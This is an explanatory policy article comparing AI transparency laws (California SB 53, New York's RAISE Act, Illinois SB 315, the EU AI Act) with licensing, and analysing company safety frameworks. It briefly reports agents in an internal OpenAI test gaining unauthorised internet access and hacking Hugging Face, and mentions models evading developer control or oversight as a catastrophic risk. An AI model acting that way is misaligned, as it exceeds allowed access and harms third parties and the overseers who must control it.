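# Transparency Laws for Advanced AI as an Alternative to Licensing

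## How does a transparency law differ from a licence?

A transparency law for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) requires the companies that build the most capable AI systems to disclose how they handle the dangers. They must publish their safety practices, describe the risks of each new model when they release it, and report serious incidents to a government office. The law also protects employees who reveal what a company has left out. Companies can train and release models without permission under a transparency law, whereas under licensing, also called prior approval, they must wait for a public authority to agree.

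The systems in question are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models whose training takes more computation than a legal threshold. California sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. Lawmakers worry that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a large cyberattack without human direction, or escape its developer's control. The leading transparency law is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) credits it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The European Union's AI Act also requires disclosures, some to the public and some to governments.

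### Who decides, and when

If a law requires a licence, a company cannot release its model until the authority approves it, so the model stays off the market if the authority does nothing. A transparency law lets the company release the model on the day it chooses, whether or not any official has read the paperwork.

Both approaches are old. In the United States, a pesticide maker must satisfy regulators, who examine toxicity studies, before it can sell its product. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that even this strict system allows conditional registrations and emergency exemptions when farmers need them. By contrast, the first federal rule on cigarettes, in 1966, required manufacturers to print a warning on the pack but let them keep selling.

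Requiring developers to notify the government is also different from requiring them to get its permission. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, made developers notify the federal government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and made some of them share the results of safety tests. *AI Model Registries* (2024) notes that no model had yet passed that threshold. The developer of such a model would have had to notify the government but could have released the model without waiting for a response.

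Suppose a company finishes training a frontier model in March and wants to sell access from 1 June. In April its own testers find that the model gives unexpectedly good advice on growing a dangerous virus. Engineers add filters that block most such requests, but competent people could disagree about whether the filters are good enough.

Under a licence, the company sends its test results to the authority. Officials read them and may run their own tests, and they ask the company for more results. They can approve the release, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as letting only vetted laboratories ask the model about virology. If they need until August, the company loses two months of sales and the public has to wait for any benefits from the model. If they approve the release and the filters then fail, they share the blame.

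Under a law like SB 53, the company itself decides whether to release a model. It must follow its safety framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and summarise the results in a transparency report. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires the report "before, or concurrently with" release, so the company may publish both at the same time. If outside scientists read the report on 1 June and conclude that the filters are weak, they can say so publicly. Customers can stay away, the state Attorney General can sue if the company broke its own framework or misled its readers, and legislators can change the law. But none of them could have stopped the release, so if somebody uses the model to make a weapon in its first week, they can respond only after the harm.

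Disclosure can still affect testing before June, because a company that knows it will have to describe its virology tests has a reason to run good ones in April. The strength of that reason depends on who reads the report and what they can do in response.

### Why the choice bears on power

A government body that can refuse permission to release a model can also demand concessions in return for granting it. Developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a frontier model and earn nothing from it until release, so they have a strong reason to please whoever grants permission. If the criteria are vague, officials can ask for things that have little to do with safety. *AI Model Registries* describes China's mandatory registry as designed mainly to manage the effect of generative AI on public opinion. A registry need not be a licence, but if it were, a government with that purpose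 could pursue it by withholding permission. Governments also have this leverage under de facto licensing, where developers need government consent in practice although no law requires it.

Without a permitting body, the decision stays with a few companies. California's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) observes that high development costs let a small number of large firms dominate the market for frontier models. It also cites a warning that those who control powerful systems may use them to suppress dissent or spread propaganda. Nobody elected these firms, and a mistake by any of them could harm people who never used its product.

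A frontier company decides whether to release a model, and it has most of the facts relevant to that decision. A licensing requirement gives a regulator part of the decision, whereas a transparency law requires the company to share the facts but still lets it decide.

### SB 1047, which was neither

Licensing had prominent early supporters. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged a US Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. Congress did not enact a licensing requirement. Some doubted that licensing would work. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), which proposes standard disclosures by developers, cites a 2023 law review article by Neel Guha and colleagues on the feasibility of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and an essay whose title calls licensing neither feasible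 nor effective against AI risks.

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that people still sometimes mistake for a licensing bill. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The bill also barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

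That bar and the Board of Frontier Models, a nine-member state body the bill would have created, make SB 1047 look like licensing. But the bill did not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Developers would have judged for themselves whether the risk was unreasonable, and would have submitted a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after the first release. The board would have approved regulations, such as updates to the computing threshold, but not individual models.

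SB 1047 would have held companies to a standard set by others, as licensing does, but let them act without prior approval, as transparency laws do. The state could have taken a company to court for breaking the standard. A judge might in principle have blocked a release, since the Attorney General could have asked for an injunction. But the state would have had to prove its case, whereas an applicant for a licence has to persuade the state.

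Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Eight California members of Congress had written to him calling its concerns "hypothetical", as the San Francisco news site Mission Local recalled in autumn 2026, and OpenAI's leadership had opposed it. In his veto message, however, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols (Newsom, 2024). He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to basic functions, without considering whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted a law based on empirical analysis of where the technology was heading.

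Newsom's objections to SB 1047 are not arguments against prior approval, which the bill did not require, and they don't clearly support SB 53 either. SB 53, which he signed a year later, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, reserves its heavier duties for companies with large revenues, and applies regardless of the setting in which a model is used. The main change is that its duties are lighter. The worry about false security is a weaker objection to SB 53, because a law that mainly makes companies explain themselves promises the public less.

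Senator Scott Wiener replied to the veto that voluntary commitments are not enforceable and that companies now faced no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

### "Trust but verify" and the road to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead a working group on frontier models. Its final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, appeared on 17 June 2025 and endorsed no bill. The report's guiding principle was "trust but verify", meaning that the state should let developers design and explain their own safety practices, because they understand their systems best, while outsiders check whether the explanations are true.

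The case for requiring disclosure rested on how little companies were disclosing. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index of major developers, in which average transparency scores were 34% on training data, 31% on measures against risk and 15% on the effects of models after release. A government that knows so little is badly placed to write detailed rules. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a response to the dilemma that rules that come too early may lock in methods that do not work, while rules that come too late leave people exposed. The law therefore starts by making companies produce evidence.

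Bommasani and colleagues conclude from history, above all from tobacco, that transparency alone is insufficient and that someone independent has to check what an industry claims. Cigarette makers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while the same companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not accuse AI companies of the same motives.

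The comparison with tobacco makes disclosure look more effective than it is in one respect, as the working group partly acknowledges in its report. A smoker who reads a warning can quit, but nobody can opt out of the effects of a widely used AI system on society as a whole. A transparency report therefore protects the public only if it reaches somebody who can act on it.

SB 53 began in 2025 as a smaller bill by Senator Scott Wiener, with protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster. In July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that he had rebuilt it around the working group's recommendations. That version still had some of the "verify" half. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, earlier drafts provided for independent audits from 2030 and penalties of up to $10 million. Amendments on 5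 September, meant to address opponents' concerns, removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so the act does not protect outside testers who report alarming findings.

The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September by 45 votes to 7, according to the provisional count in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The Senate agreed to the amended text the next day by 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. He presented it as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, as summarised in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Anthropic, one of the companies the law covers, had supported the bill. In its letter to the Assembly committee,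 it welcomed disclosure duties in place of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates" and said the bill would formalise what it and several competitors already did.

The distance between the two bills is easiest to see side by side.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release | The developer | The developer |
| Limit on release | No release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | No state standard; the developer must follow its own framework |
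| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; the developer describes how it uses third parties |
| State body | Board of Frontier Models | No new regulator; the Department of Technology recommends changes to definitions |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
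| Largest civil penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Cloud providers | Must check customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | No such duty |

Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have reached $10 million for a model at the bill's $100 million cost threshold. That is ten times the maximum under SB 53.

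Some of those involved now regret that California enacted SB 53 instead of SB 1047. In summer 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal test had gained unauthorised internet access and hacked the company Hugging Face. California officials found that the event fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered it. Newsom's office responded that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

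Wiener has a fair case about reporting, judging by the text of the vetoed bill. Under SB 1047, reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The bill's ban on dangerous releases would probably not have applied to an internal test, because it exempted use of a model for training or "reasonable evaluation". Even under SB 1047, OpenAI would not have needed anyone's consent to run such a test.

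## What do the existing laws require, and of whom?

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 and is still the only American law of its kind in effect. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) both start on 1 January 2027, though Illinois delays its most demanding duties until 2028. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

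New York and Illinois took most of their wording from California's SB 53, so an account of that law also covers much of the other two. The AI Act goes further than all three because it requires companies to reduce their models' risks as well as describe them.

### Which companies SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 applies one test to the model and another to the company, according to the text reproduced in AGORA, a public database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

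The threshold of 10^26 operations includes the original training run and whatever the developer adds later, such as fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks). A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much computing power. Only computing power that the company itself uses counts, so a start-up that lightly adapts another company's frontier model probably falls outside the definition.

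A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Its affiliates are any companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same owner. A small laboratory inside a technology giant therefore counts as large, while an independent start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold little does not.

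The safety duties all concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. Information that people could easily find elsewhere does not count, nor does a fall in a company's share price. The definition also doesn't cover harms such as discrimination by a hiring system or a chatbot's effect on a teenager, which fall under other laws.

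### What every frontier developer owes

The transparency report that every frontier developer must put on its website by the time of release has seven basic items:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

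None of these is about safety testing. A developer can meet the duty as part of a longer document, such as the "system card" that many laboratories already publish with a new model.

The act calls release "deployment" and defines it as making a model available to a third party. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count. A company can therefore send an unfinished model to outside testers, or use a model internally for months, without having to publish a transparency report.

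Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering them. The category is limited mostly to events that have already caused injury or catastrophe. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

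Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. A good-faith statement that was reasonable in the circumstances does not break this rule. Developers also may not punish safety staff for reporting serious dangers or violations.

### What large frontier developers owe on top

A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. The framework must explain how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous and tests for them, what protections it then applies, and how it reviews those protections before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the response to incidents, and the danger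 that a model used internally will get around human oversight. The remaining subjects are the use of recognised standards, the use of outside assessors, internal governance, and updates to the framework.

SB 53 lists the topics a company's framework must cover but lets the company decide how to address each one. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so the public may not learn of a weaker rule until weeks after the company adopts it.

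Large developers must also summarise in the transparency report their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. They can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

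The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A company is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. The act does not define how to count violations, so a company that published a flawed report and left it online for a year could be liable for one violation or many.

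SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that ignores its duties breaks the law but faces no fine under the act, though its employees can still sue over retaliation. The legislature's findings mention a wish to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". That is a better reason for giving smaller developers lighter duties than for giving them duties without a penalty, and a company that has trained a model above the threshold is not obviously behind the frontier.

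SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Cal OES may also designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer could then follow the federal rule instead, and breaking it would count as a violation of SB 53.

SB 53 appears not to have been amended in California's 2026 legislative session. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlights two new AI auditing laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a state-recognised framework that includes independent verification organisations, but it mentions no change to SB 53's thresholds or duties. The next opportunity for change comes with the Department of Technology's first recommendations on the act's definitions, which are due by 1 January 2027.

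### Three companies in California

Suppose three independent companies each release a new model in California. The first had $600 million in revenue last year and trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The second trained an identical model but had only $80 million in revenue. The third trained its model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold.

- The $600 million company is a large frontier developer and owes everything described above. It needs a published framework that it follows, a transparency report with risk summaries, quarterly summaries for Cal OES and prompt incident reports. It must also give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. Each violation could cost it up to $1 million.
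- The $80 million company owes the seven basic items, incident reports, truthful statements about catastrophic risk, and protection for safety staff, whom it must notify of their rights. It needs no framework and does not have to publish any test results. The Attorney General cannot seek the $1 million penalty from it.
- The company below the threshold owes nothing under SB 53, whatever its revenue. The act does encourage reports of incidents with smaller models, but only from companies that are already frontier developers.

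Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford the paperwork, but a poor measure of whether its model is dangerous. The first two companies have released the same model, so the danger to the public is the same. If the model can help somebody make a biological weapon, customers of the $600 million company can read a summary of how it tested for that. The $80 million company may lawfully publish nothing about it, and staying silent does not break the rule against misleading statements.

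The positions of the two smaller companies can also change without a new model. If a technology giant buys control of the $80 million company, the giant's revenue counts too, and the heavier duties apply. If the company below the computing threshold uses another 2 × 10^24 operations for fine-tuning, its total rises to 1.01 × 10^26 and it becomes a frontier developer. That company therefore has to keep a running count of its computing, including work done after the main training run.

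### New York: a faster clock and a standing office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced almost all of the original text. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's thresholds, two tiers of developers and ten subjects for a framework. It covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state.

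Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did, whichever comes first. They therefore cannot wait for an internal investigation to finish before reporting. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Again, only large frontier developers face these penalties, and only in a suit by the Attorney General.

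Reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, whose costs the large developers share. The office can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements, so New York's duties could grow without a new statute. Cal OES has no comparable general power. The final act is otherwise narrower than California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier versions.

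### Illinois: the first compulsory audit

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law's thresholds, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and penalties of $1 million and $3 million match New York's. Developers must send incident reports to both the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Unlike New York's law, the Illinois law protects whistleblowers, in terms close to California's.

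Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies from January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin on 1 January 2028. On a plain reading, transparency reports are due in the first year, although their risk summaries depend on a framework that Illinois will not require until 2028. The gap should matter little in practice, since a large developer doing business in California will already have a framework.

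Starting in 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of published documents and anything else it reasonably needs, though the company can require the auditor to read this material on site and take no copies. The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material departures, and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

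The auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework. If the framework sets a lax standard and the company meets it, the auditor can report full compliance. The audit still requires an outsider to compare the company's promises with its internal records, and neither California nor New York requires that comparison.

### The European Union: duties to reduce risk

The AI Act covers models trained with far less computation than California's threshold. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* puts the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of California's figure. Developers of such models must produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly a danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities.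 The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but the developer can contest that.

All three companies in the California example would pass the 10^25 mark, so each would face the heavier duties if it sold its models in Europe. The AI Act has no revenue threshold for those duties. The experts who led the drafting of the relevant rules said, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years and urged the Commission to keep the rules aimed at the most advanced models.

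The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out the four heavier duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. The duty to mitigate has no direct equivalent in SB 53. A company in California must follow whatever framework it has written, but the European Commission can argue that a company's protections are inadequate even if it fully followed its own plan.

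A Code of Practice gives these duties detail. Signing it is voluntary, and signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that have not signed must persuade the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. By May 2026 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while Meta had stayed out, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

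The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires more than a Californian framework does. A signatory must define tiers of risk, state which protections each tier would require, and justify its criteria for accepting a risk. It must also estimate when it will build a model that reaches a higher tier than any of its current models. If it judges a model's risk unacceptable, it must add protections and reassess the model.

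The timing differs too. A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The company does this itself and doesn't need official approval. Before release, it must also send a Model Report on the risks and protections to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. BCLP gives the deadlines for reporting incidents as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

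Most of this material goes only to officials. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when needed to reduce risk, and that some safer models are exempt. European regulators therefore learn more before a release than California's regulators do, though the public may learn less.

Fines can be much larger in the EU, where the European Commission's *Article 101* sets a ceiling of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. For the $600 million company in the example, 3% is $18 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The $80 million company, which California cannot fine under SB 53, could in theory owe the full €15 million, though the Commission has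 to keep fines proportionate. The current Article has a single ceiling for every kind of breach, although Christoph mentions a lower one of 1% for withholding information or access.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |
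| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 (presumption) |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | None |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published | Sent to the AI Office; summary published if needed |
| Report on a new model | Published by release | Published by release | Published by release | Sent to the AI Office before release |
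| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 days for serious cyber breaches |
| Incident reports go to | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office |
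| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 | No yearly audit; the Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Main enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |

### Can any authority stop a release?

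None of the three state laws gives an official the power to approve or block a model's release, or to order a company to take a model off the market.

The New York and Illinois acts each have a clause that resembles a licence. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the administrative costs. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and does not depend on whether a model is safe. Neither act gives officials grounds for rejecting a complete statement. A company that fails to file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, or $365,000 for a full year.

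The European Commission has a stronger power. Under *Article 93*, as amended to 27 July 2026, it may "where necessary and appropriate" request a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It may also request protective measures, but only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. Oddly, withdrawal is the graver step, yet the Article requires only that it be necessary and appropriate.

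The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. Otherwise the Commission can make its request, and a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply faces a fine of up to the usual ceiling. Before imposing the fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company could in principle refuse and keep selling while it fought the case, but the Commission considers how long an infringement lasted when it sets the fine.

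A developer can still release its model without waiting for the Commission to read the Model Report, so this is not prior approval. Withdrawal and recall make sense only after a model is released. The wording about restricting availability is less clear, and the Commission might try to use it just before a release if a Model Report alarmed it. It would have to act quickly and justify the request.

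The European Commission does not seem eager to go that far. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls technical dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Its first enforcement step was to ask AI laboratories for information about their security, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*.

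## Do safety frameworks bind the companies that write them?

SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to follow the safety framework it has written, but sets no limit on how much risk a frontier model may pose. Under the penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can owe up to $1 million per violation.

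In July 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's abilities and test results. Its framework had promised to share evaluation results, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). That promise was voluntary, because SB 53 was not yet in force. A large developer that broke such a promise today could be fined for the breach, and perhaps fined again if it had told the public that it was following its framework, because the act's ban on misleading statements also covers what large developers say about their compliance (text in AGORA).

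But the duty to follow a framework covers only what the framework promises. Suppose one company's framework says that outside biologists will test every new model for two weeks before release, and the company cuts the test to two days. It has broken its framework, even if the model turns out to be harmless. A competitor that never promised outside testing can release an identical model without any and still comply with its own framework, although it knows less about its model than the first company does.

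### Why let companies write the rules?

The main argument for letting companies write their own safety frameworks is that they understand their own systems best, which is also the reasoning behind "trust but verify". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, makes a similar case in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (2026). He thinks that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the leading laboratories are best placed to write good ones, and that the documents will improve only with real-world experience. Ball was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this, which he disclosed.

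Biological risk shows why a legislature might struggle to set safety thresholds in law. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer show that a model is safe, but they don't show that it is dangerous either. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If a statute had fixed a pass mark on the quick tests in 2023, regulators would now learn very little from it. A company can revise its safety framework much faster than a legislature can amend a law, and Anthropic issued five versions of its main safety policy between February and July 2026.

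Some evidence also suggests that self-set standards change what companies do. Anthropic says that its policy led it to build the filters it activated in May 2025, which block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. It had committed to such protections once its models became capable enough. This is the company's own account, and it might have built the filters anyway, but it is at least an example of a company following a burdensome rule it had set for itself.

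Ball concedes that publishing a safety framework is not enough. He wants independent bodies to check whether companies follow their frameworks, and expects those bodies to learn enough over several years to help write common standards. California's law requires companies to publish their frameworks but does not require the independent check.

### A vague promise is the hardest to break

An outsider with access to a company's model can test a promise that attackers will get past its filters less than 1% of the time. To enforce a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, a prosecutor has to persuade a judge that the safeguards were inappropriate, while the company's experts argue otherwise. SB 53 added the risk of a penalty to firm promises that had mainly carried a risk of embarrassment, so a cautious lawyer now has a reason to replace "will" with "may".

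The law limits how far this can go. A framework has to cover the ten required subjects, and the state can fine a company that fails to publish a "compliant document", so a short statement of good intentions would presumably not comply. But the act requires a company to describe its approach, and it is unclear how vague that description can be before it stops complying. Stelling and colleagues note that it is also legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

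A legal minimum can also lead a company to weaken a stronger voluntary promise. In its first framework, Microsoft promised an explicit discussion every six months of how to improve the document. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), the February 2026 version changed the interval to at least every twelve months, and the company's change log describes this as aligning the schedule with regulatory obligations. SB 53 requires a review once a year.

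Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI examined the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the people who make the decisions. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed everything.

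Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI scored 16%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. No company gave a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attackers. None scored above 50% on having a clear policy to halt development if its protections proved inadequate. xAI, for example, said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Several companies also tied their promises to what competitors do. Meta's threshold, for example, applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a dangerous model might not cross it if a rival already offered something similar.

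Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so these scores do not measure how safe the companies are. A company with careful practices and a thin document would score badly. The researchers deliberately used a demanding benchmark for a young field and marked down discretionary wording. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score so that readers can disagree. The study predates SB 53 taking effect, and several companies have since revised their frameworks.

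The results from Stelling and colleagues give some reason to think that companies could promise more. They combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. An imaginary company that copied all of these practices would score 54%, three times the median. This probably overstates what is feasible, because no company has shown that it can keep all of those promises at once. Also, for 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five leading developers, and a company with less capable models may find a strict promise easy to make.

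### What happens when the promise changes

A company that finds its framework inconvenient does not have to break it. It can rewrite it.

SB 53 lets a company weaken its safety framework without anyone's consent, though the company must publicly justify any material change within 30 days. The act doesn't define a material modification or set a standard for an adequate justification. It also doesn't require the company to list the changes or keep the previous version online, so a reader may have to find an old copy and compare the two line by line to learn what the company no longer promises.

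Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions that seven companies made to their safety frameworks. He counted a change as material if it altered who had to act, when they had to act, how firm the commitment was, which cases it covered, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a bad result. He then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

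xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes, and for 252 of them (64%) the reader would not have learned this. That is a strict test, since it counts a change as silent even when the company mentioned the general subject without saying what had happened to it. If such mentions count as disclosure, the figure falls to 30%.

The examples below, all from Zhu's comparison, show what these changes look like.

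| Company and date of new version | Earlier promise | Later promise | What the company's account disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Third-party evaluation at the company's discretion | Nothing about this change |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A threshold for AI speeding up AI research, with doubled progress as an example | The same threshold without the example | That it had "sharpened" its definitions |
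| Meta, April 2026 | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if protections reduce the risk enough | The change itself |
| xAI, June 2026 | Deploy only if the model is dishonest less than half the time on a set test | General criteria for acceptable risk | No account published |

xAI made its change after SB 53 took effect. Replacing a number with general criteria looks like a material modification, which would require a published justification under the act. But the act does not define that term, so xAI could argue that the change doesn't qualify.

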